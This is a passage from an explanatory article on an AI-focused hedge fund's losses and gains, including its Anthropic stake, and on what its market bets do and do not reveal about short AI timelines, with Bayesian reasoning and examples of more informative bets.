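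Investors could lose money this way without believing in short timelines. Third Point, Dan Loeb's hedge fund, lost 6.8% in the same quarter, mostly on AI infrastructure. *Dan Loeb rechnet beim KI-Boom nach* reports that he had also shorted companies likely to lose from AI, and that these positions, meant to limit his losses, increased them. Shorting AI's losers is largely the same bet as buying its winners, so both positions can lose money at once.

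The fund's returns since September are not public, but its disclosed holdings did badly. SharonAI, an Australian computing company and the fund's largest disclosed shareholding at $441 million, fell by 58% in October. Nebius, on which the fund held call options, fell by 35%. As Singh notes, the filing doesn't show whether the fund still held these positions when they fell.

Its largest private investment, a stake in Anthropic bought in early 2025, did much better. At the price of the November 2026 listing, the stake was worth 14.8 times what the fund paid, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's shares closed at $91.88 on 27 November, above their offer price, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). The German article *65 Prozent Verlust* (2026) reports that Anthropic makes up about half of the $10 billion the fund still manages.

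### What a profit says about timelines

A profit is evidence for short timelines only if it was more likely with short timelines than without them. Suppose you start 20% confident in short timelines, and you think AI shares had an 80% chance of a large gain if short timelines were correct and a 60% chance if AI was merely going to be a very profitable product. Seeing the gain should raise your confidence to only 25%.

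The bond short is probably even weaker evidence, since deficits or a central bank's fight against inflation could have made it profitable without any change in beliefs about AI. Losses can be just as uninformative. The July collapse showed that Aschenbrenner had borrowed too much, a mistake he could have made whether transformative AI was two or fifty years away.

We also hear more about funds that succeed. Suppose a hundred small funds each make a risky bet with a 5% chance of multiplying their money by five. About five will succeed even if none of the managers has any insight, and journalists will want to interview those five. When Fortune (2025) profiled Aschenbrenner that October, investors credited him with unusual foresight for his essays and early bets, though others thought his ideas were mostly well packaged and well timed. Nine months later, the fund had lost two-thirds of its value.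 A fair test would include every fund that made a similar bet, but nobody has a list of those that quietly closed.

Aschenbrenner chose the right industry early and explained why in public beforehand, so his success was probably not all luck. But someone who expected only a long building boom could have bought the same shares. His access to the industry may also have helped. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* reports that his fund arranged the first meeting between Anthropic and SK Hynix, and that he is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive. He says in his letter that the couple never discuss confidential company information.

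### Results that would be more informative

A bet tells us more about timelines when an ordinary AI boom would make it lose. Aschenbrenner's letter contains some predictions of this kind. He expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, in 2028. He also expects bonds and property to collapse, and Nvidia eventually to be worth little because AI that improves itself will erode its advantages in chip design. An ordinary boom should be good for Nvidia, so if a bet against the company made money while demand for chips kept growing, that would be better evidence than any profit from owning its shares. It would not be conclusive, because Nvidia could also lose to ordinary competitors.

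A large profit from shorting ten-year TIPS would also be informative. If investors came to believe there was a 50% chance that money would be worthless within ten years, a ten-year zero-coupon TIPS would lose half its value. Fiscal worries or a tougher central bank would be unlikely to cause a fall that large, especially if yields rose quickly after evidence of faster AI progress and inflation did not rise. The thirty-year bond in the example took almost four years to fall by 28%.

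Anthropic's revenue will test the fund's forecasts sooner. Annualized revenue was $81 billion in October 2026, and Aschenbrenner thinks it could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under heavy regulation. Professional investors expect $120 billion to $200 billion, according to Freedom Bunker. Reaching $1.2 trillion would require growth of about 78% a quarter. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 47% in the third, and at the third-quarter rate it would reach about $490 billion by the end of 2027. That would be far more than investors expect and would show that Aschenbrenner understood the AI business better than they did. It would still be less than 2% of US GDP, so it would not show that AI had transformed the economy.
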